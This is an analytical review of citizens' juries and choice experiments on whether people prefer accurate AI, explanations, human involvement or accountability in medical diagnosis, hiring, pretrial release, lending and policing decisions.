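In a citizens' jury, members of the public spend several days listening to experts and questioning them before voting on a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two such juries, which considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the systems less accurate. The juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each had 18 members and met for five days in February 2019. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and attitudes to automation, and paid them £500 each.

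The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and dealing with offenders who might reoffend. For each use they chose between three kinds of system. An expert system was less accurate than human experts but could explain every step. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, was as accurate as the experts and could show which factors mattered but not how. A deep learning system was more accurate than the experts but explained nothing. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

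| System | Stroke | Kidneys | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors said a more accurate system would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. They saw little need to explain a stroke diagnosis, since doctors don't normally do so. One juror compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but not the order in which the balls came out.

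Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that there was always one best person for a job. They thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they hoped explanations might help offenders reform and help officials notice biased data. Some doubted that AI could judge a person's potential to reoffend at all, while others thought it might correct the biases of human decision-makers.

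These reasons help explain the difference between the votes. Whether someone has had a stroke is a question with a right answer, so it is clear what an accuracy figure measures. If people disagree about who the best applicant is, a system can only be accurate by somebody's standard, and applicants may reasonably want to know whose. But most of the jurors' reasons for wanting explanations weren't about accountability. For example, a rejected applicant who wants to do better next time needs advice rather than someone to answer for the decision.

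Jurors raised accountability only in the medical cases. One group asked who would be responsible if a wrong diagnosis killed a patient, and one juror thought an explanation was relevant only if something went wrong and there was an inquiry. These were also the cases in which most jurors voted for the system that gave no explanations. Some of them may have wanted a hospital to be accountable for that system, but the three options differed only in accuracy and explanation, so they couldn't vote for this.

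The kidney case also shows how much people's ratings can differ from their choices. Thirteen jurors said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that gave one, so at least ten voted to give up something they considered important. Van der Veer and colleagues suspect a similar gap in a survey of 170 physicians, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI, because nobody asked them to accept lower accuracy in return. Physicians may also want explanations because they often have to account for their decisions.

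### What deliberation adds

Most people who answer a survey about AI have had little reason to think about the difference between accuracy and explanation. The jurors spent five days on it. They heard witnesses argue for different positions, could question them, and gave reasons for their votes. An independent panel checked the materials for bias. The jurors' votes are therefore better evidence than survey answers of what people would want if they understood the choice, but weaker evidence of what the public thinks now.

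Thirty-six people are also too few to estimate percentages precisely. Even if they had been a random sample of the population, a vote of 20 out of 36 would be compatible with support anywhere from about 39% to 72%. Their opinions weren't independent either, because the jurors had spent a week discussing the question together. In the recruitment case, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle option, the system with partial explanation, while those in Manchester divided equally between the three systems, so the overall majority for partial explanation depended on Coventry.

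The majorities in the medical cases are too large to dismiss in this way, and the two juries voted alike. The reason for the different result in medicine is less certain. The witnesses in those cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. In the other cases, they were recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. Hearing from someone waiting for a kidney may have made it especially easy for jurors to imagine the harm an error could do.

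Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not give people a right to an explanation in every situation. This matches what most jurors preferred, but five still wanted at least a partial explanation of a stroke diagnosis. Most people's willingness to give up an explanation doesn't settle whether a hospital may refuse one to those who want it.

The hospital also can't use the votes to choose between A and B, because B offers a doctor who is responsible for the diagnosis, not a program that explains it. People may care much more about having a responsible doctor than about getting an explanation. In a Danish choice experiment, having a responsible doctor mattered more to participants than the system's performance.

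## Choice experiments in health care

The Danish result appears to favour system B, in which a doctor is accountable for each diagnosis. But in an American experiment published in March 2026, the AI's performance mattered more than whether a clinician was present. The results conflict less than they seem to, because only the American participants could choose systems that were worse than a doctor.

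### How a choice experiment works

The features that vary at random in a choice experiment are called attributes, and the values that each attribute can take are called its levels. If accuracy is an attribute, for example, its levels might be 90% and 95%.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a medical facility with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth photographs the rash, and an AI system makes an initial diagnosis. Here is an example of the choices they faced, between two visits that cost the same:

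- In visit 1, the AI performs better than a specialist and a clinician is present. The local hospital has certified the AI, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hasn't approved it. Its training data came disproportionately from people who were white, male and wealthy.
- In visit 2, the AI performs about as well as a general practitioner and no clinician is present. The FDA has approved the AI, but the local hospital hasn't certified it. The patient learns nothing about its training data.

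Someone who prefers visit 1 may want the better AI, the clinician or the local certificate, and researchers can't tell which from a single choice. Each person made six choices, which gave the researchers 36,000 visits to compare. Because the levels varied at random, visits with and without a clinician were much alike in every other respect, so if people chose visits with a clinician more often, the clinician must be the reason.

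The size of that difference is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes from a baseline level to another, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. A clinician's presence had an AMCE of 0.184, or 18.4 percentage points. Since people always chose one of the two visits, they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. In about half the pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so when only one of them had a clinician, people must have chosen it about 68% of the time.

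Other researchers report an attribute's relative importance. They first estimate a part-worth for each level, which measures how much that level adds to or subtracts from an option's appeal. An attribute's relative importance is usually the gap between its highest and lowest part-worths, divided by the sum of these gaps across all attributes. This figure depends heavily on which levels the researchers offered. If every car in an experiment cost between $20,000 and $20,100, price would have almost no relative importance, even to people who worry about money.

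### Denmark and Singapore

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 Danish adults. In each of 12 tasks, people chose between three AI systems that a hospital might use to diagnose or treat them, or answered "None of these". The systems varied in six attributes, which the researchers had picked with the help of two focus groups:

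| Attribute | Best level | Worst level | Range | Share of all ranges | Published importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | Physician (1.900) | System (−1.900) | 3.800 | 48% | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As good as a physician's (1.106) | None (−0.836) | 1.942 | 25% | 27.3% |
| Testing for discrimination | Tested (0.602) | Not tested (−0.602) | 1.204 | 15% | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician (0.267) | Equal to a physician (−0.319) | 0.586 | 7% | 6.6% |
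| Type of decision | Diagnosis (0.123) | Treatment planning (−0.123) | 0.246 | 3% | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Less severe only (0.060) | Less and very severe (−0.060) | 0.120 | 2% | 1.5% |

The ranges add up to 7.898, so responsibility has a relative importance of 3.800/7.898, or about 48%, and performance has 0.586/7.898, or about 7%. The published figures differ slightly because they match another calculation, which divides each attribute's best part-worth by the sum of the six best part-worths. For responsibility, this gives 1.900/4.058, or 46.8%. The two methods would agree if every attribute had two levels, because each best part-worth would then be half the range. Explanation and performance have three levels, so their best part-worths can be more or less than half the range.

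Either way, responsibility matters most. Suppose two systems differ only in performance and responsibility. The first performs as well as a physician, and a physician is responsible for its decisions. The second performs significantly better but is itself "responsible". Their part-worths differ by (1.900 − 0.319) − (−1.900 + 0.267) = 3.214. In the statistical model that researchers normally use for such choices, the odds of preferring the first system are *e* raised to this difference, or about 25 to 1, so someone with the average Danish part-worths would choose it about 96% of the time. Choices in a real population would be less one-sided, because people's part-worths differ.

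Some groups cared more about performance, especially younger people and those hopeful about AI. Performance had an average weight of 0.66 among the most educated and 0.18 among the least educated, both far below the 1.90 for responsibility. People with a chronic illness had much the same preferences as everyone else.

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, surveyed 596 people in Singapore in 2023 using an adapted version of the Danish questionnaire. Responsibility again ranked first at 31.5%, followed by explanation at 27.7% and testing for discrimination at 15.9%. The quality of the AI's suggestions accounted for only about 9%.

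The fall from 46.8% to 31.5% may partly reflect how importance was calculated, so it doesn't show that Singaporeans care a third less about having a responsible doctor. Toh and colleagues tested whether importance varied with a respondent's age, so they must have calculated it separately for each person. If half the respondents want hospitals to use AI only for minor illnesses and the other half want it for severe ones too, the average part-worths will be close to zero, but each person's range may be large. That may be why disease severity had an importance of about 11% in Singapore and 1.5% in Denmark. Since the percentages must add up to 100, a larger share for severity leaves less for responsibility.

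Toh and colleagues also say that Singaporeans had a stronger preference for explanation than for a responsible doctor, although responsibility was the more important attribute. They mean that an explanation as good as a doctor's had the highest part-worth of any level. But explanation has three levels and responsibility only two, so comparing their best part-worths is misleading. The Danish method of calculating importance would have put explanation first in Singapore for the same reason.

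### Performance first in the United States

Bracic and colleagues found a different order. Each effect below is the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people choose a visit:

| Feature of the visit | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI performs about as well as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
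| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious medical centre | No such certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 |

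People also rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust each diagnosis. Trust here means confidence that the diagnosis is right, which is a looser sense than Baier's. The ratings followed the choices closely, except that an AI as good as a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, although the two had almost the same effect on which visit people chose. Some people may therefore want a clinician for reasons other than confidence in the diagnosis, such as having someone to talk to.

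### Better than adequate

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, which is true over the range they offered, from an AI that is worse than a general practitioner to one that is better than a specialist. The 32.5 points are the difference between those two extremes. Ploug and colleagues did not offer an AI that performed worse than a physician, because they thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce one. They acknowledge that including such a system would probably have given performance more weight.

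To compare the experiments fairly, we can leave out the worst performance level in the American one. Moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than the 18.4 that a clinician adds. If we treat the effects in the table as ranges, performance accounts for about 35% of the total and the clinician for 20%. Without the worst level, performance falls to about 18% and the clinician rises to 25%, although people's preferences are the same.

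This suggests that people first require adequate performance, and then care more about having a human involved than about further improvements. If so, most patients would reject an AI that performed worse than their doctor, no matter who was accountable for it. Given two good systems, they would choose the one that involved a doctor, even if the other performed somewhat better.

The American preference is much weaker than the Danish one. Suppose people choose between seeing a clinician who uses an AI as good as a general practitioner, and using an AI that is better than a specialist, without a clinician. If the effects add up, about 50 + 18.4 − 13.4 = 55% would choose the clinician, compared with 96% for the similar choice in Denmark. The different statistical models probably explain some of the gap. The Danes were also choosing who was responsible for decisions in a hospital, while the Americans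 were choosing whether to see a clinician about a rash.

It is also uncertain whether "adequate" marks a real threshold. In the American data, the step up to a general practitioner's level adds 19.1 points, and the next two steps add 5.7 and 7.7. People may care less about improvement once an AI is as good as a doctor. But "worse than a general practitioner" could describe anything from a slightly weaker AI to a dangerous one. If respondents imagined a dangerous one, the first step was a bigger improvement than the others. The experiments also don't show how many percentage points of accuracy people would trade for a clinician's involvement, because both groups of researchers described performance in words.

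A second problem is that the effects are averages. Suppose a clinician adds 6 points when the AI is worse than a general practitioner, and 16, 24 and 27.6 points at the three higher performance levels. The average is 18.4. We'd expect this rising pattern if people thought about human involvement only after ruling out bad systems. But if people wanted a clinician mainly to catch a bad AI's mistakes, the four figures could run in the opposite order and the average would still be 18.4. A clinician would then matter less than extra performance when the AI was already very good, and the threshold reading would be wrong. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) discusses how to estimate such interactions between attributes. Bracic and colleagues report only the averages, which fit both patterns.

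### Evidence from Germany and Australia

A German experiment gives some evidence against a threshold. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, described AI systems in a municipal hospital to 3,030 people and varied the systems' features at random. This was a vignette experiment, so people rated each description separately instead of choosing between two. Each person rated one system for diagnosis and one for treatment on a scale from 1 to 7.

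Reliability explained more of the variation in people's answers than any other feature. For diagnosis, an AI that made wrong decisions more often than doctors got 0.78 points less support than one that made them equally often, and an AI that made them less often got 0.70 points more. The similar size of the two effects suggests that people also valued improvement beyond a doctor's level. Both effects were larger than the 0.41 points that support gained when doctors made the decisions and the AI only collaborated with them. Doubling costs also reduced support slightly more than taking the decision away from doctors did.

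That comparison understates how much people cared about control, because another feature also concerned control. Support was 0.86 points lower if doctors could neither trace nor monitor what the AI did than if they could trace it and monitored it constantly, the largest single effect on support for diagnosis. If the effects add up, support falls by 0.41 + 0.86 = 1.27 points when an AI decides alone and nobody can trace or monitor it. Making it more reliable than doctors would raise support by only 0.70. Germans seem to value improvement beyond a doctor's level and dislike an AI that nobody supervises. Since tracing and monitoring always changed together, we can't tell which mattered more. No version of the description covered who would answer for a wrong decision.

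*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 802 people in Australia who were eligible for screening. The AI in the experiment was always more accurate than at least 75% of radiologists, and sometimes more accurate than all of them. If the threshold reading is right, human involvement should matter more than accuracy when AI is already this accurate, and on average it did. Replacing two specialists who could see the AI's results with the AI alone reduced appeal by 1.153 units. Each additional percentage point of radiologists that the AI outperformed added 0.022 units, so going from 75% to 100% added only 0.55.

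Most of the loss came from removing the last human specialist. Replacing one of the two specialists with the AI caused a loss of 0.300 units. An AI that outperformed another 14% of radiologists would offset this loss. Removing the other specialist added another 0.853. Using the AI to decide which scans a specialist needed to see caused a loss of 0.628, more than replacing one specialist but less than replacing both.

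But this average hides a deep disagreement. Pearce and colleagues divided the respondents into three groups with similar preferences:

- For about 40%, accuracy was the most important attribute. Using the AI alone cost so little appeal in this group that the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.
- About 42% were strongly averse to AI. Using it alone cost almost 3 units, more than any improvement on offer could make up for.
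- The other 18% had strong objections to foreign ownership of the AI and to every reduction in human reading. The estimates for this group look unreliable, since they imply that people preferred less accurate AI.

An average value for human involvement is therefore misleading for the first two groups. A screening programme that used AI alone would suit many women in the first group and might deter many in the second. Pearce and colleagues estimated that replacing one of the two specialists would reduce participation by 5.3% among women who had been screened before. They also estimated that introducing AI more accurate than 62% of radiologists, the level they assumed for current systems, would reduce participation by 21.9% compared with waiting for AI that outperformed all radiologists. In this calculation, accuracy could affect participation more than losing one specialist, though the 62%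 figure is outside the range of accuracy that respondents had considered.

### How typical is the Danish result?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 choice experiment studies covering 30 uses of AI in health care. By their count, effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30. One example is *Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Clinicians Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, whose 2017 and 2020 samples both put accuracy first. Responsibility came first only in one study in Denmark and one in Singapore. Those two results aren't fully independent, because the studies used nearly the same questionnaire and shared two researchers.

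This count is only weak evidence that the Danish result is unusual, because just five of the 27 studies included an attribute that the reviewers classified as responsibility. It couldn't come first in the other 22. The reviewers list accuracy as the most important attribute in the Australian screening study, although their method, applied to that study's average effects, would put the role of the AI first. They also point out that an attribute's importance depends on the levels offered. One Chinese experiment varied the accuracy of a diagnosis from 60% to 100% but the time it took only from 0 to 30 minutes, so accuracy was likely to look more important.

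The AI's purpose also matters. Ploug and colleagues mention an experiment in which industry experts chose AI systems for maintaining aircraft turbines. Performance had 61% of the weight in their choices and explanation 20%, almost the reverse of the Danish order for those two attributes. Most members of the English citizens' juries also preferred accuracy to explanation in medicine, so this preference is not confined to industry experts.

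### What the doctor stands for

Bracic and colleagues treat a clinician's presence as a form of human oversight. But their respondents read only that a clinician would be present during the visit, not that the clinician would check the diagnosis or be accountable for it. People might want a clinician there to examine the rash, explain the treatment or reassure them. A hospital could provide all this without making anyone accountable for the AI's mistakes.

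Ploug and colleagues asked about responsibility, but the only alternative they offered to a responsible physician was a responsible AI system. As Bryson argues, software can't be held responsible, so respondents may have taken this option to mean that nobody would be. They couldn't choose a hospital that accepted responsibility as an organisation. Their answers are therefore good evidence that they wanted somebody to be responsible, but much weaker evidence that it had to be a doctor.

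Patients sometimes want institutions to be accountable as well. *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis* found that 76% of patients asked about AI that reads prostate scans thought the hospital should be accountable for a misdiagnosis, 70% the radiologist and 55% the developer of the program. In the American experiment, FDA approval and the two certifications would together add 30 points, more than a clinician does, if their effects can be summed. But approval and certification are mainly evidence that a product works, and they don't necessarily give a patient anyone to complain to.

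People may also want a doctor because they expect her to catch mistakes, just as those who wanted managers to have most of the say may have thought managers made fewer mistakes. The researchers described how well the AI performs, but not how often patients get the right diagnosis after a doctor has checked its result. The 18.4 points for a clinician may therefore partly reflect a preference for reliability.

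Researchers could separate these motives by telling participants the error rate of the whole process, including any corrections by a doctor. They could independently vary whether a doctor is present, whether she can overrule the AI, and whether she, the hospital or nobody has to answer for mistakes. If people still accepted a higher error rate to have a doctor who had to answer for mistakes but did not reduce them, they would be valuing accountability for something other than reliability.

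Even then, the choices would be hypothetical. None of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed compared what people chose in a survey with what they did as patients. The American respondents also had to choose one of the two visits, whereas a real patient might stay at home, or live somewhere with no clinician to see. And researchers told them how the AI performed, who had approved it and what data it had learned from. Patients rarely receive such information in practice, as Bracic and colleagues note, and may be able to see only whether a doctor is in the room.

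## Choice experiments in hiring, courts and lending

The health-care experiments couldn't show whether patients want a doctor to answer for the AI's mistakes or only to catch them. A 2026 experiment on hiring came closer to separating these motives, because participants were told each system's error rate, and what they could do about its errors varied independently of that rate.

### Two reasons to care about procedure

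Long before AI, psychologists asked why people care about procedures as well as results. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), Thibaut and Walker argued that people want a say because it gives them some control over the outcome. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Lind and Tyler argued that people also see how an authority treats them as a sign of their standing.

Suppose an employer's software rejects a nurse's job application by mistake. On the first account, she values a right of appeal because a second look may get her an interview. On the second, she might value it even if she expected to lose, because an employer who has to hear her objection treats her as someone whose objections count.

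Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite two earlier findings that favour the second account. Lind and colleagues found that people judged a procedure fairer if they could state their views, even when it was too late to change the decision. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much.

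The accounts differ on how much applicants should value an appeal as a system gets worse. If the software wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified applicants and appeals correct half of these mistakes, five people benefit. If it wrongly rejects 30 and appeals still correct half, 15 benefit. An applicant who wants an appeal only to correct mistakes should therefore value it about three times as much in the second case, while one who wants it as a sign of respect should value it about equally in both.

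### What job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 people in the United States who were looking for work. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems, saying which they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in six ways:

- The AI decided alone, or it screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or it made suggestions to a human who decided.
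- The system wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.
- Applicants did or did not receive a meaningful explanation.
- They could or could not ask for a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out).
- They could or could not have a human review a rejection (an appeal).
- The system did or did not undergo an independent audit for bias.

The first column of figures below gives each feature's effect, in percentage points, on the chance that people choose a system. The second shows how much that effect changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%.

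| Feature | Effect on choice | Change as errors rise | 90% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involved, compared with AI alone | +27.2 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% added 28.5 points, about as much as involving a human. Cutting them from 20% to 10% added about half as much, so the comparison with human involvement depends on the range offered, as in the health-care experiments.

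The second column of figures matters more for the two accounts, and it shows almost no change in the value of an appeal. The value may have been steady, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a rise. To distinguish between these possibilities, Wang and colleagues set a bound, published before they examined the data, that treated a change of up to 5 points in either direction as negligible. They then ran an equivalence test, checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lay within the bound. The appeal, the opt-out and the audit all passed, and the appeal and the opt-out would have passed even with a bound of 3 points.

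The test is less convincing for the audit because 5 points is large compared with an average effect of 6.8. The confidence interval includes a rise of 3.2 points, which would make the audit's effect about 50% larger at the highest error rate than at the lowest.

The error-correction account poorly predicts how much job seekers valued an appeal. Each percentage-point reduction in the error rate raised a system's chance of selection by about 1.4 points. An appeal that reversed half of all wrongful rejections should therefore have added about 7 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and 21 points when it rejected 30%. Among job seekers, it added about 15 points in both cases. If the 1.4 rate also held below the range that Wang and colleagues tested, eliminating wrongful rejections at a 10% error rate would have added about 14 points, so even an appeal that corrected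 every mistake would barely account for the 15 points.

### Why human involvement was different

Human involvement failed the equivalence test because its confidence interval extends below −5. Involving a human added 28.5 points at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If people wanted a human to catch mistakes, this effect should have grown as mistakes became more common, but it shrank overall.

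The effect of having a human involved fell only at the highest error rate, and another standard statistical model, which uses odds instead of percentage points, showed no significant fall. Wang and colleagues therefore don't conclude that people care less about having a human involved when a system performs badly.

The wording may also have affected the result, because it was unclear whether the stated error rate applied before or after the human had decided. Someone who read that a human makes the decision and that the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants could reasonably infer that the human wasn't catching many mistakes. On that reading, the 30% already includes any corrections the human made, so the human's value must come from something other than correcting errors.

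Two of the arrangements involved a human. In one, the human received the AI's suggestions about every applicant and could still choose someone the AI would reject. In the other, the human saw only the applicants who had passed the AI's screening. Job seekers preferred the first arrangement by just 3 points, and the preference didn't grow as errors rose. They apparently cared a great deal about having a human decide, but not much about whether the human would see the applications that the AI got wrong.

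### Other ways to explain the appeal's steady value

This evidence doesn't prove that people want an appeal as a sign of respect, and Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. Applicants may doubt that appeals work when a system makes many mistakes. For example, if they expected appeals to correct 75% of wrongful rejections at the lowest error rate but only 25% at the highest, they would expect appeals to help 7.5 people in every 100 in both cases. Applicants may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer mistakes than its stated error rate suggested.

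A simpler possibility is that people value an appeal because it gives them another chance, even if the software was right to reject them. Applicants often don't know whether they are qualified, and they want the job either way, so they might value an appeal regardless of how many qualified people the software rejects. This could fit Thibaut and Walker's account, because wanting control over an outcome isn't the same as wanting the correct outcome.

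An appeal also differs from accountability. In this experiment it meant only that a human would review a rejection. Nobody had to justify the original decision to the applicant or face consequences for it, as Bovens's definition requires. The audit comes closer to his idea of a forum because an outsider examines how the system treats different groups, but job seekers valued it least. An audit does little for an applicant who thinks the software assessed her wrongly. People may care much more about being able to challenge a decision about themselves than about whether the employer has to answer to someone.

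Lawmakers have chosen different safeguards. As Wang and colleagues point out, New York City requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias and to explain how applicants can request an alternative process, but doesn't require employers to provide one. The EU's data protection law gives people a qualified right to human intervention and to contest decisions that software makes alone. The popularity of appeals suggests that applicants would prefer the European right, though it would be less useful to them if human reviewers deferred to the software.

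Employers that use AI in hiring can't assume that applicants accept it just because they apply. On a scale from 1 to 5, job seekers on average rated their intention to apply to such employers at 3.24 and the employers' right to decide in this way at 2.85. About 8% doubted that right but still intended to apply, perhaps because they needed the work.

### Choosing who decides about other people

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked 9,030 Americans to compare ways of deciding whether defendants should wait for trial in jail or whether a bank should lend money to applicants. The respondents would not be subject to these decisions themselves. Each saw ten pairs of decision-makers. Some saw only humans, some only algorithms, and some chose between a human and an algorithm every time.

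The decision-makers differed on three statistics. For the courts, these were the crime rate among people mistakenly released, the share of low-risk White defendants wrongly held in jail, and the same share for minority defendants. For the banks, they were the rate at which borrowers defaulted and the shares of low-risk White and minority applicants wrongly refused a loan. Bansak and Paulson treated the gap between the White and minority shares as a measure of unfairness.

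The effects below are the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people choose a decision-maker when each figure rises by one percentage point:

| Figure that rises | Courts | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| White people wrongly held or refused | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Minority people wrongly held or refused | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| Gap between the two groups | −0.2 | −0.8 |

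Bansak and Paulson conclude that efficiency, meaning a low crime or default rate, mattered most to respondents and fairness least. Respondents gave about as much weight to closing a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups as to reducing wrongful detention by three points in both groups. When Bansak and Paulson later asked them directly, about a quarter named fairness as their top priority, more than named a low rate of wrongful detentions or refusals. As in the citizens' juries, people gave up something they called important when they had to trade it against other goals.

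The conclusion about efficiency depends partly on how the researchers divided up the harms. If wrongful detention rises by one point for both groups, a decision-maker's chance of selection falls by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 points, more than it falls when crime rises by one point, so respondents did care about innocent people being jailed. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge that the figures aren't fully comparable and that the label "crime rate" may have made crime seem especially important. They also note that respondents had to work out the gap between the groups for themselves. But people with a college degree, and those who took longer over the survey, gave the gap no more weight than others, so difficulty with the subtraction is probably not the whole explanation.

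### How much it mattered that the decision-maker was human

When respondents had to choose between a human and an algorithm, with equal performance on average, they chose the human about 54% of the time for pretrial release and 52% for loans, gaps of 7.6 and 4.3 percentage points. Bansak and Paulson calculate that an algorithm would have to lower the crime rate by 8 points to make up for not being human. By their own estimates, about half that reduction should be enough. The algorithm was chosen about 46% of the time and needs to gain only 4 points to match the human, because every choice it gains is one the human loses.

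The averages also hide opposite preferences. In the court scenario, about a third of those who chose between a human and an algorithm believed that algorithms were both fairer and better at keeping crime down in the real world, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. About 40% believed that judges did better on both counts, and they chose the human 63% of the time. Both groups had seen performance figures that favoured neither side overall.

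Some respondents may have distrusted those figures and relied on what they already believed. If so, part of their preference for a human was a preference for reliability. But Bansak and Paulson asked about these beliefs after the ten choices, so some respondents may have given answers that justified what they had just chosen.

Respondents weren't told whether anyone could appeal, demand an explanation or hold the decision-maker responsible. They might have assumed that judges, unlike algorithms, answer for their decisions. Even then, accountability can't have mattered very much to the average respondent, since judges were chosen only 54% of the time.

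### Appeals, explanations and a rejected loan

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose application for an online loan had been rejected. The versions differed in whether the bank explained the decision and whether an employee reviewed the cases in which the algorithm had low confidence. They also differed in whether Kim had no right to contest the decision, could object and supply new information, or could ask a different human to decide again.

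Explanations made people think Kim had received better information. Either way of contesting the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Oversight by an employee had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed. In a further analysis, the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one.

The result for contesting the decision is partly true by definition. The researchers measured procedural fairness by averaging seven ratings, and the one that rose the most was about whether the decision could be corrected. But people also thought Kim had more of a voice, which doesn't follow automatically from having an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice rose from −1.84 to −0.81 if Kim could supply new information and to −0.65 if Kim could ask for another human. Both averages are negative, so people didn't think either kind of appeal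 gave Kim much of a say.

The result for oversight may have been weak because the employee did so little. She saw only the doubtful cases, and readers could not tell whether Kim's was one of them. In their written comments, 75 participants asked for more human involvement, including some who had read the version with an employee. A few wanted a human to make the final decision every time.

A later experiment found a clearer benefit from involving a human. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) asked 223 participants about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. They considered a human working with AI more able and more benevolent than AI alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also credited the human with more integrity. Involving a human apparently made the process seem fairer because people thought better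 of the decision-maker's ability and integrity. Seeing a decision-maker as able is close to expecting reliable decisions, while integrity is more a matter of moral character, so people may want a human for both reasons.

### A police search that finds something

People also judge fairness by results. Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, asked 642 people in the UK to read about a police decision. In one scenario, a sergeant stopped and searched some men who looked suspicious, and either found items that could be used in a crime or found nothing. In the other, an inspector sent more officers to a high-crime area, and the extra patrols either reduced crime by 16% or made no difference. The sergeant or inspector relied either on his own knowledge and experience or on an algorithm.

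People considered a decision fairer when it turned out well, whether the officer had used an algorithm or his own judgement. Averaged over both scenarios, the use of an algorithm had no significant effect on perceived fairness. The analysis doesn't support the abstract's statement that people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair. People considered the algorithm slightly fairer than the sergeant's own judgement for the search, but less fair than the inspector's for the patrols. Hobson and colleagues suggest that people may know about bias in stop and search and so be more willing to let a machine decide whom to search.

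Trust followed a different pattern. Hobson and colleagues measured it by asking whether the officer had acted effectively and appropriately, which is a looser sense of trust than Baier's. The officer's use of an algorithm didn't affect trust in the search decision, but people trusted the patrol decision much less when he used one. Success raised trust in both scenarios.

Finding something in a person's pocket doesn't make the decision to search him any fairer, because the sergeant had the same evidence beforehand whether or not the search found anything. People who judge a decision by one lucky result may therefore come to trust a system without good reason. People who read about a successful use of an algorithm became more supportive of police algorithms in general than people who read about an unsuccessful one. A police force could therefore win public support by publicising a few successes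 and never releasing the algorithm's error rate.

The experiment is also weak evidence about accountability. A named officer made the decision in every version, so the experiment didn't test whether readers would accept a system that nobody was accountable for.

### Why job seekers cared more about having a human

The job seekers gave human involvement much more weight than Bansak and Paulson's respondents did. When only one system in a pair involved a human, the job seekers' average choices imply that they picked that system about 77% of the time, compared with 54% for court decisions and 52% for loan decisions.

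Part of the reason may be that the two groups had different things to lose. Crime by a released defendant could affect anyone who took the survey, while wrongful detention usually happens to somebody else. Job seekers were thinking about their own rejection, and they saw no figures for what a bad appointment would cost the employer. An appeal is also mainly useful to the person who can make one, although onlookers can value it on someone else's behalf, as the people who read about Kim did. Wang and colleagues didn't include a group of onlookers, so they can't say how much the applicant's point of view affected the results.

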